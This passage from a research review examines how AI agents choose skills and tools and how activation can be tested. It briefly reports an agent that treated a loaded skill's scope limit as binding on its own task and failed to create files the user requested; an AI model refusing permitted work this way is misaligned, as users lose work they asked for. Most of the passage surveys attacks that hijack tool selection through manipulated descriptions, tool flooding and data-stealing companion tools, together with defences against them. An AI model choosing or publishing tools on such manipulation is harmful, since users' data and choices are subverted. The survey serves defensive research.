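| GPT-5.5 | About 56 | Not by 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 27 | About 6,500 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded at about 46 distractors and collapsed at about 35,500. These boundaries are less precise than they look. The failure rates for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten test requests at each size, and with so few, a single request can move a boundary a long way. The effect of similarity appears in all three models in the table and is consistent with the other studies.

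A user with 60 skills for unrelated jobs may therefore have fewer misfires than a user with five spreadsheet skills. Merging near-duplicates addresses the cause directly. Li also had the model choose in two stages, first a group of similar skills and then one skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and Li counted only one of them as correct, so some of the errors would have done no harm in practice.

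### Why written exclusions can fail

One way to prevent misfires is to state what a skill is not for. *SkillAxe* measured the effect of such exclusions only with embeddings. Kang tested them with an agent by adding "not for" labels to a collection of 16 skills, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. With about 100 tasks per version, chance could explain a drop of this size, so the result doesn't show that exclusions reduce accuracy, but it also gives no sign that they help.

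Kang's explanation is that such labels describe a boundary without making it easier to observe. "Not for accounting" leaves the agent to decide whether a question about the office budget is accounting. The tasks that all of Han and colleagues' models handled correctly support this, because they contained something visible, such as the name of the wrong framework. "Not for Google Sheets links" should therefore work better than "not for complex spreadsheets". A positive condition can sometimes make the boundary easier to observe too. If the description of `csv-analyzer` says the user must want a statistic, chart or cleaned table from existing data, the agent can compare that with the request and see that repairing formulas falls outside it.

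The model also has to see an exclusion before it loads the skill. A harness that shortens descriptions may cut an exclusion placed at the end, and the model reads an exclusion in the procedure only after it has loaded the skill.

An author also can't list every unsuitable request. The `csv-analyzer` author might exclude formulas and databases but not think of a request to convert a CSV file into a mailing list. Naming an alternative, as in "for formulas, use `formula-editor`", is more helpful than a bare prohibition, but only if the user has that skill. A library of 30 skills has 435 pairs that might overlap, and most public skill authors don't know which other skills a user will install.

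Wording about a skill's scope can stop an agent from doing its assigned task. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loaded a skill for building document-search applications while working on a software library. The agent concluded that the work was outside the skill's intended scope, treated that limit as applying to its own task, and failed to create the example files the user had asked for.

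### How much harm misfires do

Two studies have sorted skill failures by cause, and their figures for poor applicability look very different: 1.6% and 10.0%. They count different things.

| | Dong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 125 failures on tasks that the agent solved in another run | 528 runs with a skill, including successes |
| Label | A misleading signal about when the skill applies | Skill guidance misapplied or ignored |
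| Share of cases | 2 cases, or 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Who assigned the labels | The researchers, by agreement | A language model |

Dong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on the same tasks with different skills and with none. They counted a failure against a skill if the agent failed with it but passed without it or with a similar one. Of the 125 failures, they attributed 86 to skills on the right topic that led the agent to do part of the work wrongly or leave it out. In one spreadsheet task that asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, the agent didn't multiply the ratio by 100, so its values were about 100 times too small. Another 24 failures came from putting files in the wrong place, and 13 from a mismatch between the agent's software environment and the one used for testing.

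The 2 out of 125 figure probably understates the problem. Dong and colleagues selected the additional skills for their similarity to ones already chosen for the task, so few clearly unsuitable skills were available to misfire. The count also excludes misfires that didn't make the task fail. The study gave each failure only one label, and some of the 86 skills might not have loaded if their descriptions had been narrower. The study does show that loading a skill on exactly the right topic can still make an agent do worse.

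The 10.0% figure hardly measures misfires. Jiang and colleagues had a model write each skill from earlier attempts at the same task, so every skill was meant for the task on which they tested it. Their label covers both agents that applied the skill too mechanically and agents that ignored it, which are nearly opposite faults. The labels are also somewhat doubtful, because the model that assigned them attributed success to a skill in 10.4% of the runs that the researchers had given no skill. Either those labels were wrong or the runs had access to other skills.

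Neither figure estimates how often misfires harm an agent's work, but other results suggest that many do little damage. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents tasks with between 5 and 100 skills available. As the pool grew, the share of opened skills that were marked as correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. Some skills not marked as correct may still have been useful, and the count of opened skills includes those that an agent only looked at.

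Zhu and colleagues found that distractor skills moderately reduced completion of tasks that depend heavily on skills, but far less than having no skills did. Of 50 such tasks, Opus 4.7 completed 88% with only the right skills, 80% with five distractors added, and 18% with no skills. GPT-5.5 completed 80%, 76% and 24%. With the distractors, Opus completed four fewer tasks and GPT-5.5 two fewer.

The harm probably depends on whether the agent acts on what it has loaded. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which an agent loaded the right skill with runs by the same model without a skill. Agents did better than without the skill when they followed it closely, but worse when they followed it only in part. An agent can seldom follow an unsuitable procedure completely, so loading the wrong skill may often lead it to follow the skill only in part. Unneeded tool calls can also make good answers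 worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that 11.4% of answers that were already fully complete became less complete after the model used a search tool.

These studies measure whether the agent produced the required result, not whether it caused harm elsewhere. An agent that wrongly loads a skill for publishing a web page or deleting old records could do serious damage and still pass every test. In Claude Code, skill authors can keep such a skill out of the catalogue so that only the user can start it.

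## Descriptions written to capture requests

When two authors each write a spreadsheet skill, one skill may take requests from the other by accident. An author can also do this on purpose, by writing a description that attracts requests the skill is no better suited to than other skills are.

Suppliers write the activation conditions for their own skills and tools, and each benefits when an agent picks its product, so they have both the opportunity and a reason to write descriptions that capture requests. By contrast, a company writes the rules that start actions in its own database. An agent has little besides the supplier's text to judge by. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) found that an agent's decision to use a tool depends on the tool's name and descriptions, regardless of what its code does.

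The model treats a skill's description as both evidence and instruction. "Analyze CSV files" is evidence about what the skill does, while "Use when the user has a CSV file", the form the Agent Skills guide recommends, is closer to an instruction. A supplier can therefore influence which skill the model selects by making false claims about a skill, by pushing the model to use it, or both.

Models don't choose neutrally between equivalent tools, even when nobody has manipulated the descriptions. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave seven models sets of tools that did the same job, and the models either kept choosing one provider or favoured tools listed earlier. Their choices depended most on how closely a tool's text matched the request, and small changes to a description could shift those choices considerably.

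Suppliers and attackers can capture requests for different ends. A company that offers a spreadsheet converter may praise it in the description, which is ordinary promotion, or word the description to take requests from a particular rival. Someone with many tools can fill the search results so that the agent never sees the valid ones. An attacker whose tool steals data first needs the agent to choose it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, treats preference manipulation as a separate threat because the attacker changes which tool is selected without altering the tool's inputs or code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise separates metadata that biases selection from harmful instructions and scripts inside a skill.

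### Taking requests from equal rivals

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies the commercial case, in which the attacker is a legitimate provider in an online marketplace. The attacker can change its tool's name and description but not the tool's parameters. It can also see the rival tools, how often agents call each one, and a sample of users' requests.

Sneh and colleagues gave an agent five real tools to choose from for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses. Without manipulation, each tool received about 20% of the requests on average. They then had a language model tailor one tool's name and description. For comparison, they also added the same short passage of unverified praise to each description. As a defence, they had the agent's own model rewrite all the descriptions in neutral language before it chose a tool.

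| Model | Tailored text | Tailored text, after neutral rewriting | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, after neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

Each figure is the share of requests that went to the promoted tool. The fixed praise did better than the tailored text on five of the six models, so a provider can gain an advantage without expertise or inside knowledge. The figures for tailored text are slightly inflated because they record the best of several versions.

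Neutral rewriting removed most of the benefit of fixed praise but much less of the benefit of tailored text. One likely reason is that a rewriter can delete "best" but can't tell whether a specific claim about the tool is true. Rewriting also left names unchanged, and only the tailored version had a new name. When the provider tailored its text against an agent that used this defence, its share rose again, to between 34% and 68%.

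Rewriting has a drawback that this test couldn't measure, because all five tools were suitable. When tools differ, a rewriter may delete a clause that specifies when to use one. After shortening descriptions, Gao and colleagues had to restore some of the text in many of them to make them work again.

A simple model shows what happens if every provider does the same. Let $a_i$ be the appeal of tool $i$'s description, and let the agent choose it with probability

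$$P_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Five equally appealing tools each get 20% of requests. If one provider raises its tool's appeal by 2.9, that tool's share rises to 82%, about the share DeepSeek Chat gave the tailored tool. If the other four providers then do the same, every tool returns to 20%. Sneh and colleagues found that the tailored descriptions were typically much longer than the originals, so competing this way also uses up context, just as padding by honest authors does.

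*Les Dissonances* has some evidence that such claims cancel out. In one experiment, a tool with a reworded description competed with a real tool for the same job, such as searching the web or turning text into speech. The reworded tool received more than half of the requests in most cases, but this can be a small effect, since chance alone would give it half. For Llama 3.1, most of the effect came from its tendency to call whichever tool was listed first. Two real search tools competed successfully against the reworded tools because their descriptions already made similar claims.

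But the effect can be large. In one case, when the competing tool's description included an unverified claim about performance, Qwen2.5 chose it over an ordinary Google search tool for all 30 requests.

An agent's choice of skill can also be influenced this way. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, copied 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and changed only the descriptions. Across four models, the agent chose the copy over the original in 77.6% of paired trials, compared with about 50% expected if it had no preference.

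### Being found and being chosen

An outsider's new tool may have to appear in an agent's search results before the model can choose it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that handles the search and the choice separately.

Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less than Sneh and colleagues' provider. The attacker publishes one malicious tool on an open platform and can't see the agent's other tools, search system or model, or the users' actual requests. The researchers tested 14 kinds of request, each phrased in 100 ways, on libraries of 199 and 9,650 tools. The search returned the malicious tool among its top five results for every request with the small library and for 95% to 97% with the large one. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then chose it for 70% to 100% of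 requests. Without the attack, they picked a suitable tool 87% to 100% of the time.

A follow-up test on one kind of request, with GPT-4o, shows how much each step matters:

| Description | Returned by the search | Chosen, out of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99% |
| Only the part aimed at the search | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part aimed at the model | 65% | 63% |

These figures fit the earlier two-factor formula for activation. With only the part aimed at the model, the search returned the tool for 65% of requests, and the model chose it in about 97% of those cases. With only the part aimed at the search, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model nearly always chose a real tool instead. So reaching the shortlist isn't enough to capture requests when real tools are also on it.

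The test made the attack somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because the model had to choose exactly one tool. A real agent can also do the task itself or ask the user.

Saha and colleagues tested the search step for skills by adding a short passage to each SKILL.md and ranking the result against the 20 most popular skills in its category. When the passage was tuned to the search model in use, the skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases, whereas a skill placed at random would get there about half the time. When the passage was tuned to a different search model, the rate was 50% to 62%.

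They also tested a ranking modelled on ClawHub's, which gives credit for downloads. An altered skill with no downloads outranked 94% of newly published skills at launch, but only 40% an hour later, when the new skills had had time to gather downloads. Counting downloads therefore gives established skills some protection, provided that downloads are harder to fake than descriptions, but it does little for honest new skills.

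### Separating instructions from evidence

One defense is to train an agent's model to obey only the trusted part of its input and treat the rest as data. Shi and colleagues tested two models trained this way, StruQ and SecAlign, and the ToolHijacker attack still succeeded for 87% to 99.7% of requests.

An agent can summarise a web page while ignoring an order hidden in it, but it can't ignore a tool's description when choosing a tool, because it needs the description to make that choice. A description can therefore influence the choice by seeming relevant, even if the model never obeys any instructions in it.

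Filters also miss many malicious descriptions. A common type measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model, on the assumption that manipulated text will be less probable. Shi and colleagues tested two versions. The better one caught at most three of seven malicious descriptions, and in the large library it caught none of those written without access to a model's internal calculations. Sneh and colleagues found that manipulated descriptions had lower perplexity on average than genuine ones, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject ordinary, well-written text.

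Most of these models are now old. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, repeated several attacks on GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, which were free to call no tool, and compared them with a new attack of their own. They also ran four security scanners made for MCP tools and asked a language model to flag malicious descriptions. The ranges for success cover two sets of tasks, and those for the scanners run from the lowest to the highest of the four:

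| Attack | Success on GPT-5 | Success on Qwen3.8-27B | Flagged by MCP scanners | Flagged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous marked-up instruction | 43–77% | 29–62% | 4–100% | 90% |
| Advertising-style rewording | 36–51% | 25–34% | 0% | 0.1% |
| ToolHijacker | 81–89% | 62–72% | 0–9% | 85% |
| Dai and colleagues' attack | 90–92% | 75% | 0–4% | 0% |

The 89% success rate on GPT-5 shows that newer models can still be manipulated. ToolHijacker succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4o with one of these sets of tools, but the two studies had different set-ups, so the lower rate on GPT-5 doesn't show that models are improving. None of the laboratory studies described so far lists a GPT-6 model or Claude Fable 5.2 among those it tested, so these rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

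*MPMA* (2025) introduced the advertising-style attack and reported that it was effective and inconspicuous. In the retest it was still inconspicuous but succeeded only about 39% of the time on average across four models. Shi and colleagues describe ToolHijacker's text as free of obvious instructions, but Dai and colleagues found emphatic orders in the versions they produced, which explains why a language model could flag 85% of them.

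Filters for instruction-like text are still worth having because they stop the crudest attacks, but they are likely to flag honest authors too. Li and colleagues point out that popular, harmless tools also contain emphatic orders to use them, and the Agent Skills guide tells authors to be pushy.

### Hiding the valid tools

All the attacks above leave the valid tools visible to the agent. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker publishes so many relevant-looking tools that the search returns nothing else. In the formula for search, the chance that a valid tool reaches the shortlist then falls to zero, so the tool's own description no longer matters.

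Jawad and Brunel used a library of 11,759 tools and a search that returned five of them. Their attacker couldn't see the library or the search system but could publish hundreds of tools. On average, 145 malicious tools, about 1.2% of the library, filled all five search results for 91% of the requests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then used a malicious tool for 95% to 96% of requests. Publishing 200 untargeted tools had almost no effect.

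The 145 tools were for a single kind of request. If different kinds need separate tools, hiding the valid tools for ten kinds would take well over 1,000. But an attacker with fewer tools can still do a lot of harm, since 30 were enough to fill the results for 84% to 88% of requests.

When the results contain only malicious tools, a more careful model's only good option is to use no tool. GPT-4o sometimes did this. In a test with 100 malicious tools, they filled the results for 89.4% of requests, but the agent used one for only 84.8%, so it must have declined to use any tool for at least 4.6% of requests.

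Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against those 100 tools:

| Defence | All five results malicious | Agent uses a malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword search added to the embedding search | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Ranking for variety | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking by publisher's reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
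| At most two results per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter had no effect because the descriptions contained no instructions for it to detect. Ranking for variety more than halved the share of result lists made up entirely of malicious tools. It had a much smaller effect on which tools the agent used, since one or two malicious tools in a list can be enough for the agent to pick one.

The limit of two results per publisher worked best, but all the malicious tools came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places despite the limit. The reputation test also favoured the defence, because it gave every honest publisher the top score and the attacker a low one. A real system would also give low scores to new honest publishers. Both defences depend on publisher identities being hard to fake.

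### When the chosen tool is harmful

If a provider draws requests away from an equally good rival, the rival loses business but the user still gets a working result. The harm to the user is greater when a tool acts secretly after the agent calls it. Dai and colleagues point out that the agent receives only the message a tool returns. A malicious tool can therefore do the requested job properly while copying the user's data.

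A harmful tool can get called alongside a legitimate one instead of competing with it. Li and colleagues examined tools that attach themselves to a real tool by claiming to help with it. The agent then calls both, and the user gets the expected service. They built an automatic scanner to test this attack on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. The agent called the malicious tool just before or after at least 75% of them. Of the tools it could attach to, the malicious tool could collect data from 72% and alter the data of 68%.

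These experiments used real tools but did not attack real users. The scanner counted a tool as vulnerable if the attachment worked in three of five trial requests, so the attack might not work every time. All these rates also apply only when the agent's developer has made the malicious tool available. An agent that searches an open registry may come across a stranger's tool during any task, whereas one that uses only ten skills its owner has read is much less exposed.

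### Cases outside the laboratory

Malicious skills have reached the public. Saha and colleagues mention a campaign called ClawHavoc, and OpenClaw skills that distributed the malware Atomic macOS Stealer. They also cite a security audit that found critical issues in 13.4% of the skills it examined on ClawHub and skills.sh.

But these cases are weak evidence of how often manipulated descriptions succeed. A person may have found and installed the skill by hand, and a skill with harmful code can have an accurate description. To document a real case of capture, investigators would need a record showing that a valid skill or tool was available and that the agent chose the harmful one because of how its description was worded. The incidents that Saha and colleagues mention are not described in that detail, so there is still no real-world rate to compare with the laboratory rates.

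The commercial motive is easier to document. *MPMA* considers a provider whose paid server earns fees by winning requests from competitors, or whose free server earns money from advertising. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such advertising on public MCP servers in November 2026. Of 101,363 open server addresses, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of it, and 226 returned ads in response to test calls. The search excluded servers behind a login, so the true number is probably higher.

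Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission. Only 9.3% of all ads had an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The servers often changed the ads when a request showed an intention to buy, but the amount of disclosure stayed the same.

These ads reach the agent after it has called the tool, so they aren't evidence that operators manipulate descriptions. They do show that some operators already earn money from agents' use of their tools, and these operators earn more if agents call the tools more often. Pouryousef and colleagues also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at agents, though only a small share of servers have ads so far.

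### Approval, signatures and platform rules

Many MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, show the user a tool's description and ask them to approve the call. This helps only if the user can recognise a manipulative description. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The text from their own attack averaged 4.00, almost the same as the genuine description's 4.03, while ToolHijacker's text averaged 2.68. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, found that ordinary-looking wording can shift which skill an agent selects without reviewers noticing.

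Approval prompts would be more useful if they showed facts that the tool's supplier didn't write: who published the tool, how long it has existed, what data it will receive, and which other installed tools could do the job. Listing the alternatives would let users notice when a tool from an unknown publisher had replaced the usual one. But people who approve dozens of calls a day may stop reading the prompts.

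Approval can also go out of date. Shi and colleagues mention research showing that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it, and *Les Dissonances* describes tools that load their descriptions from a remote server when they start. Digital signatures could expose later changes if the harness accepts only the exact text that someone approved and the publisher signed. A signature also ties the text to a publisher, which would make per-publisher limits harder to evade if identities are hard to obtain. But a signature can't show that the description is true or fair, because a dishonest publisher can sign a misleading one.

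According to Jawad and Brunel, anyone with a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain can currently publish in open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry, Smithery and OpenAI's GPT Store. By default, these catalogues don't verify the publisher's identity, limit how many tools it submits or review the content in advance, and they usually act on abuse only after an agent has used the tool. Li and colleagues found no standard policy for vetting descriptions. MCP lets the server that supplies a tool's description also attach annotations, for example that the tool only reads data, but Pouryousef and colleagues note that these are optional and untrusted.

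Advertising law offers a partial model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires each ad to be labeled as an ad and to show on whose behalf it appears. Both rules depend on a person seeing the ad and its label together. With an agent, the label is text in the model's context, and the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a separate field in MCP results that marks each paid item, so that the client can display the label whatever the model writes. A registry could similarly split descriptions into separate fields for a tool's function, its conditions of use and any promotional claims. The harness could then keep the promotional field out of the model's context.

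A publisher could still put promotion in the wrong field, so the registry would need a rule about what a description may contain. Banning superlatives and claims of endorsement would be fairly easy. Banning any mention of other tools would be a mistake, because an honest author may need to write "for formulas, use `formula-editor`". A better rule would let publishers direct requests to other tools but not claim priority over them. False statements about what a tool can do would still comply, and the registry would have to run the tool to detect them.

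## Testing when a skill activates

An author can test a skill's description by giving an agent sample requests and counting how often it loads the skill. Benedetti (2026) says in *Evidence Over Anecdotes* that, in practice, engineers usually accept a change to an agent's prompts or plugins after only a run or two, because someone has to start each further run by hand and wait minutes for it to finish.

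### The standard procedure

The Agent Skills guide for authors describes a fuller test. The author writes about 20 requests and labels each one by whether it should load the skill. Eight to ten should, and these should vary in wording, length and how openly they name the subject. The most useful are those where the skill would help but the request doesn't make that obvious. The other eight to ten should not load the skill, and the guide recommends near-misses for these. "What's the weather today?" is a useless test of a CSV skill because any description would pass it.

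The author then runs each request three times with the skill installed, so 20 requests take 60 runs. A request that should load the skill passes if its activation rate is above 0.5, which means the skill loaded in at least two of the three runs. A request that shouldn't load the skill passes if its rate is below 0.5.

Before revising anything, the author splits the requests at random into a training set (about 60%) and a validation set (about 40%), with the same mix of labels in each. The author tests every revision on both sets but uses only the training failures to decide what to change. After about five rounds, the author keeps the version with the best validation result, which may not be the last one. The author then tries that version on five to ten new requests. Anthropic's `skill-creator` skill automates the loop.

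For `csv-analyzer`, this gives 12 training requests and 8 validation requests. Suppose the author starts with "Process CSV files." and then switches to the longer description. The table shows half of the training set, with invented results:

| Request | Should load? | Loads with "Process CSV files." | Loads with the longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chart from my sales CSV | yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
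| Add a profit-margin column to `q4_results.xlsx` | yes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| My boss wants a chart from this data file | yes | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Write a script that copies a CSV into a database | no | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Update the formulas in my Excel budget | no | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Convert this JSON file to YAML | no | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The longer description fixes three failures but causes a new one, because it mentions Excel files and the budget is an Excel file. Without the near-misses, the test would have shown no failures. The author might now add that the skill is for analysing existing data, not editing formulas, and rerun all 20 requests.

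The guide includes a short script for Claude Code that searches each run's output for a call to the tool that loads skills. If a run crashes and produces no output, the script counts it as a run in which the skill didn't load, so a near-miss request can pass because of a crash. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee and colleagues plan to exclude crashed runs and repeat them. A skill that isn't installed would also pass every negative request, and those make up half of the test.

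Testers also have to decide what counts as loading a skill. In Codex and Pi, the agent opens the skill's file with its ordinary tools. Lee and colleagues will count any successful read of that file, even a partial one. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* counts a skill as loaded only if the agent reads its full content. The two definitions can give different activation rates for the same log.

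### What a few runs can show

Let $p$ be the true activation rate for one request. If the runs are independent, the chance that the agent loads the skill in at least two of three is

$$P(\text{at least 2 of 3}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

| True activation rate | Chance of passing if the skill should load | Chance of passing if it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 35% |
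| 0.4 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% |

If the agent fails to load a skill in four out of ten runs that need it, the test therefore passes about two times in three. The pass rate is the same for a near-miss prompt if the agent wrongly loads the skill in four runs out of ten.

A fairly good description will fail some requests by chance. Suppose a test runs each request three times and passes it if the agent chooses correctly at least twice. If the agent loads the skill 80% of the time for each of ten suitable requests and 20% of the time for each of ten near-misses, about 18 of the 20 requests will pass on average, and all 20 will pass only 11% of the time. An author who rewrites the description after every failure will often be responding to chance.

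Results from a whole set of requests show a drop in activation more reliably than the result from any single request. If a test runs ten suitable requests three times each, a request might pass when the skill loads in at least two of its three runs. Under that rule, if an update lowers the activation rate from 0.95 to 0.7, a single request still passes 78% of the time. But if the rate falls that much for all ten, there is a 91% chance that at least one fails, compared with 7% if nothing has changed. Counting loads across all 30 runs is better still, because the average falls from 28.5 to 21, and pass marks partly hide that difference.

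A threshold of 0.5 is far too low for a skill that removes customers' names or makes a backup. To show that such a skill loads almost always, the author can look for a long series of runs without a miss. If the true rate were $p_0$, the chance of $n$ loads in a row would be $p_0^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is higher than $p_0$, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

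If the skill loads in every run, the formula gives 59 runs for a rate of 0.95 and 299 for a rate of 0.99. Lee and colleagues use 60 runs for 0.95. Three loads in three runs support only a rate above 0.37. With one miss, the skill's author needs 93 runs to support a rate above 0.95.

Testing one request with 299 runs would cost about $27, based on the average of roughly 9 cents a run in Lee and colleagues' cost estimate. The guide suggests stopping each run once the agent has either loaded the skill or started work without it, which would make the test cheaper.

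A test that allows no misses also rejects good skills. A skill with a true rate of 0.99 gets through 60 runs without a miss only 55% of the time. Repeating the test until the skill passes weakens the conclusion, because a skill with a rate of 0.95 has a 4.6% chance of passing each attempt and a 13% chance of passing at least one of three. Lee and colleagues may revise a skill after it fails, but they will run 60 new trials on the final version and use those for their comparisons.

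All this applies to one request. Running "make a chart from my sales CSV" 299 times doesn't show what happens when a user asks for a chart from "this data file". To estimate the average rate across many requests, an author learns more from a new request than from repeating an old one. If $m$ requests run $k$ times each, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

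different requests run once, where $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one request are. If the agent always makes the same decision for a given request, $\rho$ is 1, and ten requests run three times each are worth only ten runs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth 15.

### A plan for 20,400 trials

Lee and colleagues plan to run two models in each of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi), a much larger test than a skill author would need for one skill. They published the plan in November 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

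The plan has nine hypotheses, each of which states only that some factor makes a difference, not in which direction:

| What Lee and colleagues will vary | Trials |
|---|---|
| Detail in the name and description | 5,120 |
| Near-duplicate skills competing for one task | 960 |
| A name and description that belong to different tasks | 960 |
| Number of skills installed (1, 6, 14 or 140) | 1,280 |
| Instructions that discourage skills or contradict the task | 4,800 |
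| Instructions to use skills | 2,560 |
| Wording of the user's request | 1,920 |
| Four tasks in one request | 320 |
| Whether an available skill leads to actions nobody requested | 320 |
| Basic trials for comparison | 2,160 |

The trials on the wording of requests are the most relevant to the standard procedure. Lee and colleagues will change a request in one way at a time: describing the problem without saying what to do, naming a technique, adding urgency, asking the agent to gather information first, or adding an unrelated job. If these changes have little effect on whether a skill activates, a test set needs less variety of wording than the guide recommends.

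These trials will use a skill with an activation rate near 50%, because a skill that always loads can't show an improvement. Likewise, once every request in an author's test set passes, the set can show that a later version is worse but not that it is better.

The design covers many factors, but ten runs per condition reliably reveal only large differences. If the starting rate is 50%, one comparison has only an 18% chance of detecting a change of 25 percentage points. Lee and colleagues calculate that raising that chance to 80% would take 60 runs per condition. Finding "no significant difference" will therefore be weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter.

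With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Lee and colleagues count a hypothesis as supported only if several are significant. The hypothesis about detail in the name and description requires at least 3 significant comparisons out of 15, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. They will check this for four kinds of task in each of the eight combinations, then compare the number of checks out of 32 that support the hypothesis with the 1.5 expected by chance. Support in 20 of the 32 would be convincing evidence that a factor matters, even though the individual rates are imprecise.

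### Overfitting

A description overfits if it works for the requests used to revise it but not for others. This can happen when an author copies the words of a failed request into the description.

Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tested automatic revision at Microsoft on a group-chat assistant with nine skills. A language model drafted a description, then rewrote it after receiving examples of requests misrouted with that draft. The researchers tested each new description in the assistant, leaving the other eight unchanged, on 372 requests written by product and engineering experts. The average $F_1$ score was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for the handwritten descriptions, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For one skill they timed, revision took a person 120 minutes and the automatic method 3.8.

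They also revised tool descriptions from ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools. One rewrite based on all the training errors raised $F_1$ by 4.45 points, and up to ten rounds of revision raised it by 4.65. An author may get most of the benefit from the first revision based on observed errors. The original ToolBench descriptions were crude, so a careful author will probably see a smaller gain.

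Zhou and colleagues report overfitting in two of the nine Microsoft skills. For one, which searches internal knowledge, the training score rose from 58.1% to 88.9%, but they say the new description failed to beat the handwritten one on the test requests. Their published scores don't support this. The assistant scored 81.0% on the test with the new description, 79.4% with the handwritten one and 77.1% with the first draft. The other skill's new description also scored slightly higher than its handwritten one. Because the test score covers all nine skills, even a large improvement in one skill changes it only slightly. Overfitting was rare on ToolBench, where only 2 of 48 tools gained more than 20 points in training and less than 5 in validation.

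Revising whole skills seems riskier, perhaps because a procedure can contain more details that fit only the training tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examined 36 skills produced by six automatic methods. Of the 21 that improved results on the training tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none.

A validation set protects against overfitting only if it is separate from the training failures. According to *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), several published methods check their revisions on copies or subsets of the failures that prompted them. Such a check can't show whether a revision helps with anything else.

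Even a separate validation set gives an inflated score when the author uses it to choose the best version. Suppose five descriptions are equally good, and each has a 75% chance of passing any validation request. With eight requests, the best of the five passes 7.3 on average, or 91%, by luck. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) found the same problem in methods that revise whole skills. Choosing the best candidate could by itself produce the gains these methods reported, and the revised skills did not succeed more often than the originals on test tasks.

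The guide's final check on new requests corrects for this, but five requests are too few. A description that has a 75% chance of passing each request will pass all five about a quarter of the time, but will pass all ten only 6% of the time if ten are used.

### Scores computed from the text alone

Running an agent takes time and money, so a score computed directly from the description would be convenient. *SkillAxe* offers several. A program extracts the phrases that say when to use the skill, $P^+$, and those that say when not to, $P^-$. It turns each phrase into an embedding $e$ that also reflects the surrounding sentence. The distance between two phrases is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Negative specificity is the average distance from each exclusion to the nearest positive phrase:

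$$\text{NS} = \frac{1}{|P^-|} \sum_{e^- \in P^-} \min_{e^+ \in P^+} \left(1 - \cos(e^-, e^+)\right)$$

Boundary sharpness is the smallest distance between any exclusion and any positive phrase:

$$\text{BS} = \min_{e^- \in P^-,\; e^+ \in P^+} \left(1 - \cos(e^-, e^+)\right)$$

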